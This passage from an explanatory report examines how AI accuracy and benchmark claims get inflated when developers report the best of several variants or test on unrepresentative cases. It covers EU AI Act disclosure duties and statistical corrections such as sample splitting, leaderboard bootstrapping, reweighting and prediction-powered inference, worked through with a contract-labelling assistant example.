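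Article 15 doesn't explicitly require developers to disclose how many variants they tested, which metrics they considered or which benchmarks they left out. A developer could probably meet the duty to declare accuracy by giving a single figure and naming the metric.

Other parts of the Act may require more. Instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. A regulator could argue that instructions are incomplete if they present the best of ten scores as the only one. The recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, also urge developers to avoid misleading statements about performance.

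These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national oversight bodies weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

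Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A contract assistant sold to law firms would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not require its developer to declare its accuracy.

### Cost, trade secrets and leaked tests

Developers can reasonably object that thorough testing is expensive. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that running all 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench with a full scaffold costs thousands of dollars per model, and they suspect this is usually why papers test on a subset without saying so. Dhar and colleagues say that reporting standards shouldn't force developers to run evaluations they can't afford.

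This objection applies much more to new tests than to disclosure. A developer that has already tested ten variants can publish all ten scores for almost nothing, and a program can record the settings automatically. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi added this recording to two open-source agent tools with about 30 lines of code each. Buyers can also share the cost of an outside test. At \$20 a clause, labelling 500 new clauses costs \$10,000, or \$100 each if a hundred law firms split it.

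Calculating the sensitivity curve requires only the number of variants and their lowest correlation, neither of which reveals how the company trained them. An auditor could check both figures in confidence. Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the variants themselves, since they could reveal what a company is working on.

EU law already has a partial model for disclosing evidence while protecting business secrets. When the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, opens its case file to a company under investigation, it has to respect business secrets, but it can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

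The risk of leaking the test is the hardest to deal with, because some of the most useful audit data can reveal the answers. Yang and Chen's calculations require a table showing which questions each model got right, but not the text of the questions. Even without the text, this table can reveal the answers to the contract test, because the test has only two possible labels. A developer that has its assistant's 500 answers and learns which ones were wrong can switch those to the other label and have the answer key.

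The tester could give the full table only to an auditor and publish totals for easy and hard clauses. It could release everything once it retires the test, if it has new clauses for the next one. Until then, the public has to trust the auditor, and buyers can reasonably ask who pays for the audit.

### Complete disclosure of an irrelevant test

An audit can confirm that a developer reported what it did, but the developer may have run the wrong test. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say a paper could get full marks in every category of their own marking scheme and still use an unsuitable benchmark or a model that had been exposed to the answers.

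The contract assistant's developer could register its plan in advance, publish the scores of all ten variants, report results separately for easy and hard clauses, and hire an outside firm to check everything. But if all 500 test clauses come from software licences, a shipping company still doesn't know how often the assistant will mislabel the company's contracts.

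## Which statistical corrections work, and what do they assume?

If the contract assistant's developer discloses all ten variants and the contents of the test, a statistician can remove much of the bias from the assistant's score. The crudest correction subtracts 1.9 points, the inflation expected when the best of ten equally good variants with independent errors is chosen. But if the variants' true accuracies differ by a point or so, luck adds only 1.4 points, and the correction makes the winner look half a point worse than it is. Better corrections either prevent luck from inflating the score or estimate the inflation from the results. Correcting for an unrepresentative test requires different methods and data.

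### Sample splitting and nested cross-validation

In sample splitting, the developer picks the best variant on 250 of its 500 clauses and reports that variant's score on the other 250. Luck on the first half can't raise the score on the second, so the result is unbiased no matter how many variants there are or how similar they are.

Splitting the clauses makes the score noisier and the choice slightly worse. With half the clauses, the standard error rises from 1.2 points to 1.7. If the variants' true accuracies average 92% with a standard deviation of one point, the chosen variant's true accuracy is about 92.8% on average, compared with 93.0% when the developer chooses on all 500 clauses. The method also works only if the developer looks at the second half once. A developer who sees a disappointing score and tries another variant is reusing the data adaptively, which is the problem that the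 Ladder and the reusable holdout address.

Nested cross-validation lets every clause serve both purposes, at different times:

1. Divide the 500 clauses into five parts and set one aside.
2. Choose the best variant on the other 400 clauses. If the variants still need training, train and compare them on different portions of those 400.
3. Score the chosen variant on the 100 clauses set aside.
4. Repeat with each part in turn, and average the five scores.

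Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, points out that the result describes the selection procedure, not the model the company deploys. If the five rounds choose three different variants, for example, their average score shows how well the developer's way of choosing works. That is close to what a buyer wants to know, but it isn't the accuracy of the product on sale.

### Correcting the score or improving the choice

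Suppose a developer chooses the variant with the highest score, 94%, but its true accuracy is 92% and the best variant's is 93%. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines three quantities for this situation. The selective winner's curse is the two points by which the score overstates the chosen variant's accuracy. The global winner's curse is the one point by which the score overstates the best variant's accuracy. Regret is the one point of accuracy lost by choosing the wrong variant, and the paper shows that it always equals the selective curse minus the global curse. A reliability claim concerns the selective curse, because customers get the chosen variant.

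They compared corrections in simulated A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users and keeps the best. No method was best in every case. For the selective winner's curse, they recommend cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose a version and another to score it, then swaps the two parts. The exception is when the versions differ so much that the uncorrected score is already about right.

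The uncorrected scores did best for choosing a version because they use all the data. Corrections for bias also tend to make an estimate more variable, so a developer who only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one may be worse off with a corrected score. A developer who can get more labels should choose a version using all the existing data, then score that version on new clauses.

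### Conditional inference

Conditional inference uses all 500 clauses to choose, then asks which true accuracies are plausible for the winner given that it won. Let $x$ be its score, $c$ the runner-up's score, and $\sigma$ the standard error. If the variants' scores are independent and roughly normal, a winner with true accuracy $\mu$ scores at least $x$ with probability

$$P(S\ge x\mid S>c)=\frac{1-\Phi\big((x-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((c-\mu)/\sigma\big)}.$$

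The 95% interval contains every $\mu$ for which this probability lies between 2.5% and 97.5%.

Suppose the winner labels 470 clauses correctly, or 94%. If the runner-up labels 455 correctly, the interval runs from about 91.4% to 96.4%, almost the same as an ordinary interval, but if the runner-up labels 469 correctly, it runs from about 67% to 96%, which is too wide to be useful to a lawyer.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simpler form of the test that shows the weakness clearly. The test supports a claim about the winner at the 5% level if the winner's p-value is below 5% of the smallest p-value among its rivals. Suppose the claim is that the winner is more than 90% accurate, and its p-value is about 0.0014. If the runner-up got 455 correct, the threshold is 0.011 and the claim passes. If the runner-up got 469 correct, the threshold is 0.0001 and the claim fails,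 so building a second good product can stop a developer from supporting its claim about the best one.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes a hybrid method that limits this problem. The statistician first builds intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, then applies the conditional correction, assuming those intervals contain the true values. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid's 95% guarantee holds on average over all the variants that might have won, but no longer for the particular variant that did. An average guarantee may be enough for a regulator who oversees many products, but the buyer of one product has more reason to want a conditional guarantee.

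Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get the conditional guarantee by adding a little randomness to the choice. Higher-scoring variants are more likely to win, but the top scorer isn't certain to. Because the statistician knows the exact probabilities, she can correct for them. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the standard conditional intervals were 70% longer than theirs when the rivals were close and 18.5% longer when they were well separated. Data splitting gave intervals of similar length but picked noticeably worse options. A developer who uses the method will sometimes release a variant that didn't score highest. The developer also has to choose this way from the start, because the method can't be applied afterwards to a winner chosen in the usual way.

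### A bootstrap for leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, offer a correction that anyone can apply to a public leaderboard, provided it publishes every model's result on every task. Their method is a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a benchmark with $N$ tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw $m$ tasks at random, with replacement, where $m$ is $N^{0.9}$ rounded down. For 500 tasks, $m$ is 268.
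2. Re-rank all the models by their scores on those tasks.
3. Take the new winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on the full benchmark. The difference is its excess.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the excesses.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because luck has less effect on the full benchmark than on a smaller sample.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

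In symbols, the adjustment for first place is

$$\hat b=\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\cdot\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(\hat\tau^{(b)}_{w_b}-\hat\tau_{w_b}\Big),$$

where $w_b$ is the winner of resample $b$, $\hat\tau^{(b)}_{w_b}$ is its score there, and $\hat\tau_{w_b}$ is its score on the full benchmark. The same calculation works for second place, third place and so on.

When models are nearly tied, it helps to draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Two equally good models will still score slightly differently on 500 tasks. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500 tasks each time, treats that chance gap as a real difference and so underestimates how much the winner depends on luck. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the gap has less effect on which model wins.

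Xu and colleagues applied this correction to an early 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, each a model plus the software that runs it. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. They ranked first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry ranked first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also calculate a range of plausible ranks for each entry and group entries whose ranges share a common rank. The top group contained thirteen entries.

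The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven are weak evidence of progress, but their size doesn't prove they were luck, because the records they broke were probably inflated too.

Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 prompts to 3.86 points on one with 50 tasks. Twelve of the 14 had more than one model in the top group. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, so Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need roughly 2,500 tasks to bring its inflation below half a point.

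### How well the bootstrap works

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half, and scored them on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. The top-ranked model's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction cut this error to 0.73.

The average does not show that the correction was sometimes too small and sometimes too large. On the 50-task test with the largest adjustment, the winner's score on half the tasks was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed only 4.6 points. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the score was 4.4 points too high, and the correction subtracted 5.9.

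They also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true score, and compared several corrections for the winner:

| Correction | Average error left (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |

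Empirical Bayes pulls every score towards the average of all the models. Repeated sample splitting here splits the tasks in half 200 times, averages the drop in the winner's score from one half to the other, scales that average down to suit the full benchmark, and subtracts it from the winner's score. Typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and random scatter.

Sample splitting removed more of the bias, but the bootstrap had a smaller typical error (1.55 versus 1.64). The difference is small enough that either method is adequate. Most of the typical error remains after any of these corrections because it comes from having only about 500 tasks.

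The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project may be hard for the same models. When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same project vary together, the correction to the first-place score hardly changed, but the top group shrank from 13 entries to four. The score correction is therefore more dependable than the grouping.

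The proof also assumes that models are either exactly tied or clearly apart, and in practice the correction can overshoot when one model is well ahead. In a simulation with two models ten points apart, the true inflation was under 0.01 points and the correction subtracted 0.18. The choice of $m$ matters as well. Using much smaller resamples would raise the first-place adjustment on SWE-bench Verified from 1.1 points to 1.9. (The published 0.9 is the average for first and second place, since the leaders tied.)

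Most importantly, the bootstrap can correct only for selection among the models in the table. If a company privately tested 27 variants and submitted one, the table lacks results for the other 26, and a reader can only use the sensitivity curve for hidden variants. The 0.9 points also don't account for the leaked answers and faulty problems that led OpenAI to stop reporting this benchmark. The contract assistant's developer is in a much better position to use the method than its customers, because it has the results of all ten variants.

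### Deciding whether to accept an update

Hospitals and other users of a model often face a narrower question, which is whether to replace it with an updated version. The usual rule is to accept any update that scores better on the validation data. Sunaryono's BRIDGE is a stricter rule:

1. Divide 1,800 labelled cases into three parts.
2. Choose the best of 173 candidate updates on two parts, and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat until each part has served once for comparison.
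3. Resample the combined results 20,000 times and calculate the gain each time.
4. Accept an update only if the gain is above 0.005, on a metric that usually runs from 0 to 1, in at least 95% of the resamples.
5. If the answer is yes, choose the update to install using all 1,800 cases.

Sunaryono tested this retrospectively on 12 clinical tasks built from six sources of health data, including national surveys and intensive-care records. Each task ran 200 times with new random splits. The metric was net benefit, which here counted one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. Sunaryono used cases set aside from the start to check whether each accepted update helped. Under the usual rule, 20.0% of accepted updates did not help or made things worse, while all 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted helped.

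The clinical evidence is weaker than it looks from those numbers. It comes from a second attempt, made after an earlier run failed the study's own criterion on the same tasks with a different metric. All the usual rule's failures came from two surveys, and the difference isn't statistically significant when the six sources are the unit of analysis (p = 0.17). The accepted updates also raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, and part of their benefit came from correcting a starting threshold that didn't suit the metric.

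Requiring a clear gain may matter more here than choosing and judging on separate data. In the clinical test, a version of BRIDGE that required a clear gain but chose and judged on the same cases also accepted no false improvements. A simple holdout accepted none either, though it accepted fewer updates overall (41 to 46 per 100 decisions, compared with BRIDGE's 50). Outside the clinical tasks, requiring a gain in nearly all resamples alone helped more than cross-fitting alone. BRIDGE only determines whether to accept an update, so a hospital that wants to know how often the updated model is right still has to measure that.

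### Reweighting the test to match actual use

The law firm whose contracts are half hard can correct the developer's score without a single new label, if it trusts the developer's results for each kind of clause. Each clause in the test gets a weight equal to its kind's share in use divided by its share in the test:

$$w_{\text{easy}}=\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.625,\qquad w_{\text{hard}}=\frac{0.5}{0.2}=2.5.$$

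The weighted accuracy is

$$\frac{0.625\times388+2.5\times72}{500}=84.5\%,$$

the same as the earlier estimate for this firm.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 100 hard clauses. The standard error rises from 1.2 points to

$$\sqrt{0.5^2\cdot\frac{0.97\times0.03}{400}+0.5^2\cdot\frac{0.72\times0.28}{100}}\approx2.3\text{ points}.$$

The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a common summary of this loss. Here it is 320, which slightly overstates the precision. A random sample of 320 clauses from the firm would have a standard error of 2.0 points, but the weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.3 because the extra weight falls on the hard clauses, where the results vary most. For the same reason, labelling 100 more hard clauses would cut the standard error to 1.6 points, while labelling 100 more easy ones would leave it at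 2.3.

The calculation treats the firm's mix as known. If the firm estimated the 50% share from a sample of 50 clauses, the share could easily be off by seven points, and the standard error of the reweighted accuracy would rise to about 2.9. Reweighting also doesn't correct for differences within each group. The firm can split the clauses more finely, for example by contract type, but then each group has fewer test results and the weights become more uneven.

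### Cases that nobody labelled

Weights can also correct for selective labels. In the earlier example, the firm read only the 116 clauses that the assistant flagged, found 18 dangerous ones, and missed two among the other 884. Suppose it now reads a random 88 of those 884 as well. Each flagged clause had a 100% chance of a reading and each unflagged one about a 10% chance, so a dangerous clause found among the unflagged ones counts as ten. This is inverse-probability weighting. If $y_i$ is 1 for a dangerous clause and $\pi_i$ is its chance of being read, the estimated total is

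$$\hat D=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{read}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true total of 20, but a single estimate can be far off. There is an 81% chance that the 88 sampled clauses include neither of the two the assistant missed, in which case the firm will estimate that the assistant catches everything. If the sample includes one of them, the firm will estimate that the assistant missed ten and catches only 64%, when it actually catches 90%. A firm that finds no misses should report a range, since up to about 28 misses would be consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

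The method works only if every case has some chance of being labeled and the statistician knows that chance or can estimate it from recorded information. A random sample guarantees both. If the lawyers instead read whichever unflagged clauses looked suspicious, the weights would be wrong unless they recorded what made a clause look suspicious.

The economist James Heckman devised a correction in the 1970s for selection that depends on something unrecorded. It uses two equations, one for whether a case gets a label and one for the result:

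$$\text{labelled if } z_i'\gamma+u_i>0,\qquad y_i=x_i'\beta+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $z_i$ and $x_i$ are recorded features, and $u_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ stand for everything unrecorded. If the two are correlated, the labelled cases are a biased sample. When both are normally distributed, with $u_i$ scaled to have variance 1, the average result among labelled cases is

$$\mathbb{E}[y_i\mid\text{labelled}]=x_i'\beta+\rho\,\sigma_\varepsilon\,\frac{\phi(z_i'\gamma)}{\Phi(z_i'\gamma)},$$

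where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_i$, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The statistician estimates the first equation from all the cases, calculates the last fraction for each labelled one, and includes it in the second equation as an extra variable. For example, suppose lawyers grade the assistant's summaries out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If half the summaries get a grade and the correlation is 0.3, the graded ones average 2.4 points too high.

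To work well, the correction needs a variable that affects whether a case gets a label but is otherwise unrelated to the result, such as how busy the lawyers were that week. Without one, the answer depends almost entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution. If the label is right-or-wrong, the second equation also needs a different form. This kind of model can be fragile, and the attempt to apply it to a public table of AI results mostly failed. Reading a few randomly chosen clauses is usually less work than finding a suitable variable, and much easier to defend.

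### A few human labels and many machine ones

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators increasingly ask another AI model to judge the answers. Its mistakes would bias the score, but a small sample checked by people can measure that bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is one of several recent applications of this idea, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

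$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)}_{\text{machine's verdict on many cases}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)}_{\text{correction from the human sample}},$$

where $f$ is the machine's verdict and $Y$ the human one.

Suppose an AI judge marks 91% of the assistant's labels right on 10,000 of the firm's clauses. Lawyers check another 200 clauses chosen at random and mark 169 of the labels right, while the judge marks 180 right. The judge therefore overstates accuracy by 5.5 points, and subtracting that from 91% gives a corrected accuracy of 85.5%. If the judge and the lawyers disagree on 19 of the 200 clauses, the standard error is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 from the lawyers' labels alone. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the standard error as much as about 80 more lawyers' labels would, and those would have cost \$1,600.

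Adding verdicts from a worse judge can widen the error bars. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 as a judge on about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choices 68.34% of the time. If the two outcomes were equally common, adding verdicts this inaccurate at full weight would make the error bars about 12% wider than with human labels alone. PPI++, a 2024 refinement, gives the machine's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. At the best weight, the error bars would be about 7% narrower than with human labels alone. The 2026 paper instead trains a second model to predict where GPT-5.2 will agree with people, and keeps the verdicts on those comparisons.

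Every version requires the human-labelled cases to be drawn at random from the same population as the machine-labelled ones. If the lawyers check only easy clauses, the correction measures the judge's bias on easy clauses and leaves its bias on hard ones in the estimate.

### Kinds of case that nobody tested

Suppose the developer had tested only easy clauses, and half of the firm's clauses are hard. The weight for a hard clause would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be no results to apply it to. The assistant is right on 97% of the easy half. On the hard half it could be right every time or never, so its overall accuracy is somewhere between

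$$0.5\times0.97+0.5\times0=48.5\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.5\times0.97+0.5\times1=98.5\%.$$

These are worst-case bounds. Testing a million more easy clauses would pin down the 97% and leave the 50-point gap as it is.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the firm assumes that the assistant does no better on hard clauses than on easy ones, and no worse on hard clauses than a coin toss, its overall accuracy lies between 73.5% and 97%. The firm has no data to support either assumption, and the second is doubtful, because a system that has learned a misleading shortcut can do worse than chance on cases where the shortcut fails.

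Testing a small random sample of hard clauses helps far more. If lawyers label 30 of them and the assistant gets 22 right, its accuracy on hard clauses is probably between 55% and 86%. That puts its overall accuracy between about 76% and 91%. Labeling the 30 clauses costs \$600, at \$20 each.

| Problem | Method | Data needed | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the best of several variants | Sample splitting | Labelled cases that play no part in the choice | Cases unlike those in use |
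| Same, but all the data went into the choice | Conditional inference | Scores of all the variants, and how their errors are related | Very wide intervals if the runner-up is close |
| Luck at the top of a leaderboard | Bootstrap with fewer tasks | Every model's result on every task | Hidden variants, contamination, faulty tasks |
| An update may only look better | BRIDGE | Labelled cases and both models' answers | The updated model's accuracy in use |
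| Wrong mix of cases | Reweighting | Results for each kind of case, and its share in use | Differences within each kind |
| Labels for only some cases | Inverse-probability weighting | A known chance of a label for every case, never zero | Unrecorded reasons for labelling |
| Labelling depends on unrecorded factors | Heckman's correction | Something that affects labelling but not the result | Errors from a wrong statistical model |
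| Too few human labels | Prediction-powered inference | A random human-labelled sample, and many machine labels | Mistakes in the human labels |
| A kind of case never tested | Worst-case bounds | That kind's share in use | The whole gap, until somebody tests some |
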